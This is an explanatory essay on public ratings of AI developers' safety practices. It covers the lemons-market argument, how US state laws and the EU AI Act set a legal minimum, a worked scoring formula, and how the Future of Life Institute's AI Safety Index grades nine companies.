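# Public ratings of AI developers' safety practices above the legal minimum

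## What a safety rating is and the argument for having one

A safety rating of AI developers is a published score or grade that lets outsiders compare how carefully companies test their models and guard against the harm they could do. Several groups already publish ratings for corporate buyers, investors, insurers, and engineers deciding where to work, who must choose between developers without seeing how they work internally.

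A law firm choosing between two AI models to summarise contracts can compare their prices and count their mistakes on old contracts. But it cannot find out how long either developer spent looking for dangerous behaviour before release, or whether a manager overruled the testers. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a firm that hires an AI tool often cannot learn how the supplier follows up problems after launch. Both developers will tell the law firm that they test thoroughly, even if only one of them does.

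The law firm can't settle this by using the model for longer. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute", such as bias, only by observing a system many times or at great expense. They can't detect a "Potemkin attribute" at all without inside information, and one of the paper's examples is how much testing a system went through. The firm might notice bias after a year. But if the developer never checked whether an attacker could trick the model into leaking client files, the firm won't learn this from its daily work until somebody tries it.

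### The terms

One practice, letting outsiders test a model before its release, is enough to tell the main terms apart.

A developer might promise the practice in its safety framework, its published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Companies give these documents various titles, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework" (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A promise that no law requires is a voluntary commitment. The developer later publishes a system card with the model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that outside experts will test every major model, then report in a system card that two groups had access to that model for three weeks.

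An audit is an examination of a developer's records, controls or systems by an outside party with access to them. An auditor can therefore read the contract with the testers and discover that the three weeks were really four days. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, expect auditors to interview key staff, watch safety tests and probably sign non-disclosure agreements. Such an agreement could prevent the auditor from telling the law firm about the four days.

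An indicator is one observable item that a rating scores, such as whether outsiders tested the model before release. An indicator is self-reported if the developer's own statement is the only evidence for it, and verified if someone independent of the developer has checked or measured it.

Certification and rating both summarize such evidence in a form a buyer can read at a glance. A certifying body awards a pass, or a level, to a developer that applied and met a stated standard, so a developer that expects to fail doesn't apply. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, is a familiar example from other industries. A rater chooses which developers to grade and doesn't need their consent. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine developers, including four that did not return its questionnaire. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab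 Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any one model performs in use.

### Why care can lose money

The law firm's problem is what economists call information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more about the quality of the goods than the buyer does. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the consequences using second-hand cars ("lemons" is American slang for bad ones). Buyers cannot tell a good car from a lemon, so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who withdraw from the market.

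The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the economics prize that Akerlof shared, presents a version of his model with two levels of quality. To apply it to AI with made-up figures, suppose a buyer values a year's use of a careful developer's model at $110,000 and a careless developer's at $60,000, because the buyer expects more expensive failures from the careless developer's model. The careful developer spends $90,000 to supply the model and the careless one spends $50,000. Care therefore costs an extra $40,000 and creates an extra $50,000 of value, so careful developers ought to do well.

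But the buyer can't tell which is which. If a share λ of the models on offer comes from careless developers, the most a sensible buyer will pay for any of them is the average value:

λ × $60,000 + (1 − λ) × $110,000

If half the models come from careless developers, the average price is $85,000, and the careful developer loses $5,000 on every contract. It can leave the market or, more plausibly for an AI company, cut its testing. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $60,000 for everybody. But with these figures, the average price still covers the careful developer's costs as long as no more than 40 percent of the models come from careless developers.

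Even then, developers have little incentive to be careful. Akerlof observed that in such markets, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, and very little goes to the seller that supplied it. If one of ten equal-sized developers switches from careless to careful, the average value rises by $5,000 and all ten can charge that much more, but the one that switched pays the full $40,000 cost.

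If somebody trustworthy reveals which developers are careful, careful developers can sell at any price between $90,000 and $110,000, careless ones can sell at any price between $50,000 and $60,000, and both find buyers. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) makes the same argument with a motor-vehicle agency that helps buyers establish a car's true quality. Only the owners of lemons then decline to disclose, so buyers can infer that a car is a lemon if its owner refuses.

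In practice, sellers publish flattering results, bury or delay the rest, or make their disclosures too complicated to follow, according to research reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). This is a decent reason to prefer a rating to a scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure, since a rater can lower a developer's score for withholding results.

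Akerlof listed other remedies for the lemons problem, but they fit AI safety badly. A seller with a brand name has a reason to keep quality up because disappointed customers stop buying, but customers can't react to a skipped test they never hear about. A guarantee shifts the loss to the seller, which works for a botched contract summary but much less well for a harm larger than the seller could pay for.

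Erlei and colleagues tested whether people use information about the quality of AI systems when they have it. Participants worked through three tasks over ten rounds and could hand each decision to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Each system had an accuracy score and a second score for the quality of its data. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both. The accuracy score alone improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it helped less once lemons dominated the pool. Participants who saw both scores avoided the lemons, but they handed only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and gave up around a fifth of what they could have earned. This suggests that an incomplete rating can still be useful, and that even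 a complete one may not persuade people to rely on good systems. However, the experiment concerned accuracy rather than safety, and no seller helped write the labels.

The price example also assumes that safety is worth money to the buyer, but much of the harm from a careless model might fall on strangers. If the law firm values the careful model at only $80,000 for that reason, it won't pay enough to cover the developer's $90,000 cost, and even a perfect rating won't change that. For the rating to matter, someone else would have to care about safety, such as an insurer who pays for the harm or an engineer who would rather not cause it.

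### Five premises

A developer's legal minimum is the safety practice that binding law requires of it at a given date. A buyer who knows that two developers both comply still cannot choose between them on safety. A rating adds information when it scores practice above that minimum. The argument for having such a rating depends on five premises.

1. Outsiders can tell practice above the legal minimum apart from compliance. The line moves. Large developers once published safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB-53 now requires them to, as Stelling and colleagues note, so the mere existence of a framework no longer shows extra effort there.
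2. Outsiders can measure such practice on evidence they can trust. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.
3. The measures survive developers' efforts to score well. Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in the safety the score is meant to measure.
4. The rater can stay independent of the companies it rates. The obvious threat is an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the rated party pays the rater, but a rater can also come to depend on developers for access.
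5. People whose choices matter to developers act on the rating. They may be customers, but investors, insurers, regulators and staff would do.

Some of these failures do more harm than others. If nobody acts on an honest rating, the rater has wasted its time. If a careless developer can get a careful developer's grade, the law firm pays up to $110,000 for a model worth $60,000, and would have done better with no rating. Cihon and colleagues call this symbol-substance decoupling, meaning that the rating misdescribes the developer's actual practices. They distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, where a company meets the criteria but the criteria don't serve the goal. For example, a developer could arrange every outside test on the list and still learn little about the dangers that matter.

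The lemons example yields a rough test for the third premise, which is whether a rating's indicators cost more to fake than to satisfy. Michael Spence, who shared the prize with Akerlof, showed that a signal separates good sellers from bad only if sending it costs the bad ones enough more. Suppose each grade lets a developer charge the full value that buyers attach to it. A careless developer then makes $10,000 per contract and would make $20,000 by becoming careful, so an accurate rating gives it a reason to become careful. But if it can fake the careful grade for less than the $40,000 that real care costs, it makes even more by faking.

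### Why grade in public

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote their rubric to grade safety frameworks, which is narrower than rating a developer, but their reasons for grading also apply to ratings. Frameworks are new and will have serious gaps, which graders can find, much as peer reviewers do for a scientific paper. Companies that want to be seen as responsible may improve after a poor grade, or compete to be best in class. Alaga and colleagues hope for this "race to the top", and think it more likely if the grades are public and people regard them as legitimate. Grading also gives regulators practice they will need. Whether a future law requires companies to adopt a particular framework or only to keep risk acceptable, officials will have to judge whether a framework is good enough, and that skill takes time to build. Grades are also meant to inform public debate, since most people lack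 the expertise to spot "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is. Finally, writing down what a good framework contains helps the industry settle on best practice.

Only the race to the top depends much on people reading the grades. Graders could find gaps, train regulators and develop best practice even if no customer ever read one. Advocates of ratings also tend to emphasize the race. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says it wants to create reputational pressure against incentives that may reward profit over safety. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. This suggests that staff and officials are at least as important an audience as buyers like the law firm.

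Stelling and colleagues add what may be the most practical reason for rating companies. Once a comparison shows that one company has committed to a measure, its competitors find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical or premature.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung write that companies should not "grade their own homework". They think governments, not private graders, should make the final judgement, with help from academics and civil society. On that view, a public rating supports regulation but cannot replace it.

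The main existing schemes assess quite different things. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests the models. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, reviews safety frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores how much a company discloses, regardless of how good its model is. AI Lab Watch is the project of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman.

| Scheme | Who rates | What they rate | On what evidence |
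|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | A panel of seven outside experts | Developers' safety practices across six areas | Public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a company survey |
| SaferAI's ratings (Stelling and colleagues) | SaferAI's researchers | Published safety frameworks | The text of the frameworks |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (Exame) | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | How much developers disclose about their main models | Developers' public disclosures |
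| AI Lab Watch (Future of Life Institute) | Zach Stein-Perlman | Developers' work to avert catastrophic risks | Includes a tracker of safety research; last updated in September 2025 |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (iAfrica) | Gray Swan | How models behave as autonomous agents | Tests on 17 benchmarks |

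## Where the legal minimum lies and what counts as exceeding it

The argument for a rating depends on outsiders being able to tell extra care apart from compliance. They therefore need to know what the law already requires of a developer, which varies with where the developer operates, its size and the year.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces as *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of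 outside testers and the protection of unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

Much of the act requires developers only to describe their practices. A developer that never lets outsiders test its models could probably comply by saying so in its framework. The act also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it doesn't cover a model that leaks a law firm's client files. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is in itself a reportable incident only if somebody dies or gets hurt.

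Before passing SB 53, the legislature cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped an audit requirement planned for 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law still explicitly encourages developers to publish more than it requires, up to or beyond the industry's best practice.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 while objecting that its broad duties lacked specificity, and that the legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law. The new text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and has no section on whistleblowers. It also lets an office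 in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication rules, so New York's minimum can rise without a new statute.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the audits start in January 2028. The auditor may read unredacted documents, cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and must report any material departures from the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance and internal controls, so an auditor could approve a developer that follows a weak framework.

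By contrast, the EU AI Act imposes duties to act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the act's Code of Practice, which commits them to giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is optional, but the act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs.

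China's main rules concern services offered to the public and the content they produce. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), for example, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can sway public opinion. These requirements are hard to compare with the American and European duties. Publishing a safety framework appears to be voluntary in China, since the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one.

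The table below shows the legal duties of large developers. "Describe only" means a developer must disclose its approach but can choose what that approach is. "Absent" means the act imposes no such duty, so the practice is voluntary.

| Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Required | Required | Required from 2028 | Absent, but Code signatories send one to the AI Office |
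| Evaluate models for severe risks | Describe only | Describe only | Describe only | Required |
| Let outsiders test models before release | Describe only | Describe only | Describe only | Absent |
| Report serious incidents | Required within 15 days | Required within 72 hours | Required within 72 hours | Required without undue delay |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | Absent | Absent | Required from 2028 | Absent |
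| Protect whistleblowers | Required | Absent | Required | Required through a separate directive |
| Pause when a model crosses a danger threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Congress could still change the legal minimum in the United States. In early December 2026 the country had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The attempts to override state rules so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

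The most important bill here is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Under its original text, states could no longer create new substantive duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. All three state acts require risk transparency and incident reporting, and the Illinois act also requires audits. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a version that would set only a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text of this version has not been released.

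Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state acts are. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states and nationwide. The national standard seems the closer description for the largest developers. The three acts share their main definitions and often their wording, and a company selling across the country has to meet the strictest of them.

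### Where to put the law on the scale

A rater can refuse to grade any developer that breaks the law, which prevents a lawbreaker from advertising a B. But the law firm would learn very little from a missing grade, since the rater might never have looked at that developer. The rater would also have to know which developers comply. The states don't inspect models before release, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Until then, the rater would mostly grade every developer that no court has found in violation.

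A second option is to set the scale's zero at the legal minimum. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars, gives each car between zero and five stars. Zero stars means a car meets the standards for legal sale but lacks critical modern safety technology. One star means marginal crash protection and little crash-avoidance technology beyond what the law requires, three stars mean average safety, and five mean excellent protection with state-of-the-art crash avoidance. Euro NCAP's *How To Read The Stars* cautions that a poorly rated car isn't necessarily unsafe, only less safe than its better-rated competitors.

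Up to 2025, a car needed a minimum score in every area of assessment to reach each star level, so its weakest area could limit its rating. Suppose, with made-up thresholds, that four stars required 70 percent in every area and five required 80. A car that scored 72 percent in one area and 95 percent in all the others would have earned four stars. From 2026, the assessment has four parts, which follow the stages of an accident: driver assistance, crash avoidance, protection in the crash, and rescue afterwards.

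Euro NCAP has also made its stars harder to earn, raising its criteria in steps over three decades. It now revises them every three years, so a buyer has to read the stars together with the year of the test. A rating expires after six years even if the car hasn't changed, and until then manufacturers confirm each year that the safety equipment is still the same. Since 2016, a car has been able to earn a second, higher rating with an optional safety pack, and several features that began in such packs have since become standard on all new cars.

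This is easier for cars because authorities must approve a car before anyone can sell it, so Euro NCAP can assume that a zero-star car is legal. Carmakers in Europe also face broadly the same standards, whereas two AI developers can have quite different legal obligations. An AI rating would also have to expire in much less than six years. The state acts already require a new report whenever a developer substantially modifies a model.

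A rater can also grade companies against absolute standards and treat the law as background, as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does, although its subject areas resemble those of regulation such as the EU Code. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, ahead of xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek with an F. A reader who sees only the letters can't tell how much of a D- reflects voluntary work rather than legal requirements. Still, strict law doesn't produce high grades on its own, since Mistral, the one European company in the index, came last.

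### A score for the excess

If a rating is to measure practice above the legal minimum, the direct way is to subtract the minimum. For each practice, let p be how well the developer does on a scale from 0 to 10, m the level that the law requires, and w the weight that the rater gives the practice. Then

score = w₁(p₁ − m₁) + w₂(p₂ − m₂) + … + wₙ(pₙ − mₙ)

Alder and Birch are imaginary large developers that behave identically. Alder operates in Illinois in 2028. Birch operates only in a country with no law on AI safety, so its legal minimum is 0 for every practice. All the numbers are made up.

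| Practice | Weight | Practice of both | Alder's minimum | Alder's points | Birch's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Incident reporting | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Outside testing | 0.3 | 7 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Independent audit | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 2.7 | 6.4 |

When each developer is measured against its own legal minimum, Birch scores more than twice as high as Alder for the same conduct, and the 3.7-point gap comes entirely from the difference in those minimums. If Birch ended outside testing, its score would fall to 4.3 but remain well above Alder's, and a law firm that chose Birch on that score would be buying the more dangerous model.

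The score also creates bad incentives. Alder could gain 3.7 points by leaving Illinois without making anything safer, and every new safety law would lower the scores of the companies it binds. The score does properly measure how much a developer does without being legally required to. That might interest an engineer who wants to know how an employer will behave where the law requires nothing, but a buyer can't use it to judge which model is safer.

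If both developers are measured against the same minimum, their identical conduct gets identical scores. Both score 2.7 against Illinois law and 4.6 against SB 53, which has no audit duty and a longer deadline for reporting incidents (say 4 points instead of 6). With no minimum, both score 6.4.

But a common minimum only moves the zero point by lowering every score by the same amount, so the order of developers and the gaps between them are the same as if the rater ignored the law. It can also treat voluntary work as legally required. Under the Illinois minimum, Birch gets no credit for an audit that no law required it to commission. Using no minimum has the opposite problem, since Alder then gets 3.7 points for obeying the law.

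For a rating aimed mainly at buyers, measuring every developer against the same legal minimum distorts less than measuring each against its own. A sensible baseline is the set of rules that bind a large developer operating across the United States, including the strictest state rule in force at the time. A score above zero would then mean roughly what a Euro NCAP star means. For readers who care about voluntary effort, the rater could separately publish how far each developer exceeds its own legal minimum, as long as nobody ranks companies by that figure.

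Both versions need a value for m, which the statutes don't give. SB 53 lists what a framework must describe but doesn't specify how good the description has to be. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practice in other high-risk industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. If a framework as weak as the lowest-scoring one satisfies the act, the minimum for that practice is nearer 1 than 5, and Alder's total rises from 2.7 to 3.5. The rater would have to publish its reading of each statute, and lawyers at the rated companies would presumably dispute it.

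### When the minimum moves, or a developer misses it

California made safety frameworks compulsory because, according to SB 53's preamble, not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Audits are the next practice to become compulsory. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a framework that commits it to third-party audits. A large developer that commissions a full independent audit in 2027 is doing more than any of the three states requires. In 2028 the law will require that audit, so it will no longer earn the 1.5 points in the example above.

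That drop is fair to the pioneer, whose lead over other developers shrinks only because they now do the same thing. The law firm wants to know who is careful today, so extra points for having been early would mislead it. But the rater does need to warn readers that the scale has changed. Euro NCAP dates each rating and discourages comparison across years unless the changes to the scheme were small. An AI rater could also publish scores on both the old and new scales in the year of a change.

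A rating may be most useful between a law's passage and its start date. Illinois gave developers almost eighteen months' notice of its audit duty. Until the duty begins, an audit is voluntary, and a rating can show which developers are preparing early.

The legal minimum can also fall. If Congress revived the FRONTIER Act's original clause and a court read it as cancelling the Illinois audit requirement, every developer that continued the audits would score higher without having changed its practices. Dating the ratings deals with this too, though the rater would need to explain why everyone's score had jumped.

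A worse fault in the formula is that a developer can make up for breaking the law in one area by excelling in another. Suppose Alder raises its outside testing score from 7 to 10 and starts hiding incidents from the state, so that its incident reporting score drops from 6 to 2. The testing now adds 3.0 points instead of 2.1, and the concealment subtracts 0.8, so Alder's total rises from 2.7 to 2.8. If the rater counts only the areas where a developer exceeds the minimum, as the phrase "above the legal minimum" might suggest, the concealment subtracts nothing and the total is 3.6.

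Larger penalties would help, but a developer could still offset them with enough good conduct elsewhere. Capping the overall grade after a serious breach works better. Euro NCAP's rules up to 2025 similarly prevented a strong result in one area from making up for a weak one in another. A cap keeps what is useful in an entry condition while still giving the buyer a rating.

The rater must then decide what counts as a breach. Only the state attorney general can sue for the main fines under each of the three acts, so court findings will be rare and slow. A press accusation doesn't establish a breach, and the developer might win in court. From 2028 the published Illinois audit reports should provide better evidence, because auditors have to describe material deviations. Trivial breaches shouldn't trigger the cap. For example, New York and Illinois can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing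 to file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts, which has little to do with whether its models are safe.

Signing the EU Code is formally voluntary, but a provider that falls under Article 55 owes the underlying duties whether it signs or not. The Future of Life Institute lists signing as a voluntary commitment, in the same group as the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. If one provider signs and another proves the same conduct to the AI Office with its own documents, their practice is equal, and a point for signing only rewards how a provider chose to show compliance.

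There is still reason to give a provider modest credit for disclosure when it signs the Code, because outsiders can then see which criteria it has accepted. They may not know this about a provider that takes its own route. A rater could also give credit for anything in the Code that goes beyond the act, or for a signature from a developer that the act doesn't bind. The rest of the Code should count as part of the legal minimum.

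### Promises that become duties

SB 53 fines a large developer up to $1 million per violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York and Illinois have the same rule, with fines of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. If a developer's framework promises three weeks of outside testing for every major model, that testing becomes a legal requirement for that developer.

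Read strictly, this undermines the formula, because developers would score best by promising as little in their frameworks as the law allows. Alder scores 7 for outside testing against a minimum of 0, which earns it 2.1 points. If it writes the same testing into its framework, its own legal minimum rises to 7 and it loses those points. A rival that does the same testing without promising it keeps them.

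The rater should leave such duties out of the minimum. It should ask what the law would require of a developer that had promised only the bare essentials, and count everything above that as excess, including promises the developer can now be fined for breaking. Using the same minimum for every developer does this automatically, because one company's promises don't change it.

A promise backed by a fine should probably get more credit than one without, but not much more. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. If skipping a test let a developer release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $20 million, it would come out $19 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. The fine is also uncertain because what counts as violating a framework "remains legally unclear", according to Stelling and colleagues. Whistleblower protection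 may matter more than the fine. In California and Illinois, safety staff who have good reason to believe that their employer has broken its framework can tell the attorney general without losing their jobs, which makes a breach more likely to come out.

Developers can also lawfully avoid the fine in two ways. The first is to word their commitments vaguely. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, and the fines give companies another reason to keep the wording. The second is to change a commitment before breaking it. All three states let a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta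 have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The acts don't prevent such changes, but they create a dated public record that raters can score.

The cap on grades for developers that break the law needs an exception for breaches of a developer's own promises. Suppose one developer promises three weeks of outside testing and delivers two, while another promises none and delivers none. Only the first has broken the law, by breaking its promise. If that automatically capped its grade, it could rank below the second, which had no outside testing at all. The rater should give the first developer credit for the two weeks of testing, mark it down for the broken promise, and keep the cap for breaches of duties that the law imposes on every developer of its size.

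## How indicators become one grade

The scores for Alder and Birch in the previous section were based on four assumed practices, an assumed weight for each and an assumed total. A real rater has to choose all of these, and its choices can change a developer's grade by a full letter or more. The AI Safety Index is a good example because the Future of Life Institute publishes most of its working.

### The AI Safety Index, step by step

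The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July. The Future of Life Institute describes the index as biannual, but its homepage listed no newer edition in early December 2026.

After selecting its indicators, the institute chose which companies to grade. It wanted to include the developers of the most capable models and at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It identified the most capable models partly from the April 11 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced research.

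The index grades these nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The last column below shows each indicator's share of the overall grade, assuming all indicators in a domain count equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Share of overall grade per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, military use | 1.9% |
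| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the framework identifies and treats risks | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling future AI, safety research | 4.2% |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblower protection | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, positions on safety laws | 1.7% |

Staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from system cards, research papers, benchmark results and the press. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as their ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began.

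The staff arranged this information in grading sheets, with a column for each company. Under biological and chemical weapons, for example, they recorded that nine biologists and two chemists tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and that the company placed the model below its threshold for helping to produce novel weapons. For xAI's Grok 4.1, they listed some tests but noted that the system card assigns no risk level. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, they wrote only "Not mentioned".

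Seven outside experts used the sheets to grade the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave every company one letter grade in each domain that matched the reviewer's expertise. A reviewer of Risk Assessment therefore had to weigh the weapons tests against five other indicators, including bug bounties and the independence of outside reviewers. The institute described what each grade should mean but let reviewers decide how to weight the indicators within a domain.

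Finally, the institute turned the letters into numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and a plus or minus is worth about 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. The Future of Life Institute reports these results:

| Developer | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
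|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
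| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The gaps between the top four are large enough to be meaningful, but a small change in score could change some of the letters. A company appears to get the highest letter whose value it reaches, so 2.3 earns a C+ and 2.29 earns a C. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index to 2.28 in the summer edition, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, though one passage of the summer report still gives it a C+. If all seven experts grade a domain and one of them raises OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its overall score rises by 1 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.02, which would probably restore the C+.

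Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud means even less, because averaging the domain grades reverses it. The institute publishes those grades only as letters, which, converted to numbers, average 0.68 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.57 for Z.ai.

### What the averages can't fix

Averaging seven opinions reduces the effect of one harsh or lenient reviewer, but it doesn't correct for false company claims, because the institute can't verify them and all seven reviewers read the same statements. If a developer's system card says outside testing lasted three weeks when it lasted four days, every reviewer will overestimate the testing.

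The Future of Life Institute also admits that it struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Reviewers of governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. That is defensible, since a neutral grade would reward companies for disclosing nothing, but the law firm should read the F as a lack of evidence of good governance, not as evidence of bad governance.

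The institute concedes two further gaps. Safety culture is hard to document, so the index may undervalue it. The Current Harms domain also relies heavily on benchmarks, which miss harms such as chatbots encouraging suicidal users. However, the reviewers considered some of these cases when they appeared in lawsuits or the press.

### Which indicators, and how much each counts

The institute picked indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. This suits a comparison but leaves out practices that every company keeps secret. For example, the index doesn't measure how much a company spends on protecting its models' weights from theft. AI Lab Watch (2025) did score preparation for extreme security and gave it 12 percent of the total. None of the seven companies it rated scored above 5 percent in that category.

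Some of the indicators the institute did include are debatable. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could disagree with that policy and still test its models carefully. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, which encourages disclosure but also makes the grade partly a measure of cooperation with the rater.

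New indicators complicate comparisons over time. The summer edition added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower than in the winter, and only Meta improved. The new indicators may account for some of that decline.

The institute gave each domain a sixth of the total but set no weights for the indicators within a domain. If reviewers treat the indicators in a domain equally, an indicator in Existential Safety counts two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing, because Information Sharing has more indicators.

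Still, the choice among plausible weights may affect the ranking less than one might expect, because a company that does better in most categories stays ahead under most weights. AI Lab Watch published its weights, which ranged from 27 percent for risk assessment to 6 percent for planning. Its scores in July 2025 were 27 percent for Anthropic, 21 for Google DeepMind, 17 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta, and 3 or less for xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. If all seven categories counted equally, the top three would keep their order, with scores of 26, 20 and 15. OpenAI would overtake Google DeepMind only if the weight on sharing risk information, where OpenAI did much better, rose from 8 percent to about 23.

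### Absolute or relative standards

The institute's reviewers graded against an absolute standard, so every company could have failed. A rater could instead grade on a curve and give the best company an A, however weak its safety practices are.

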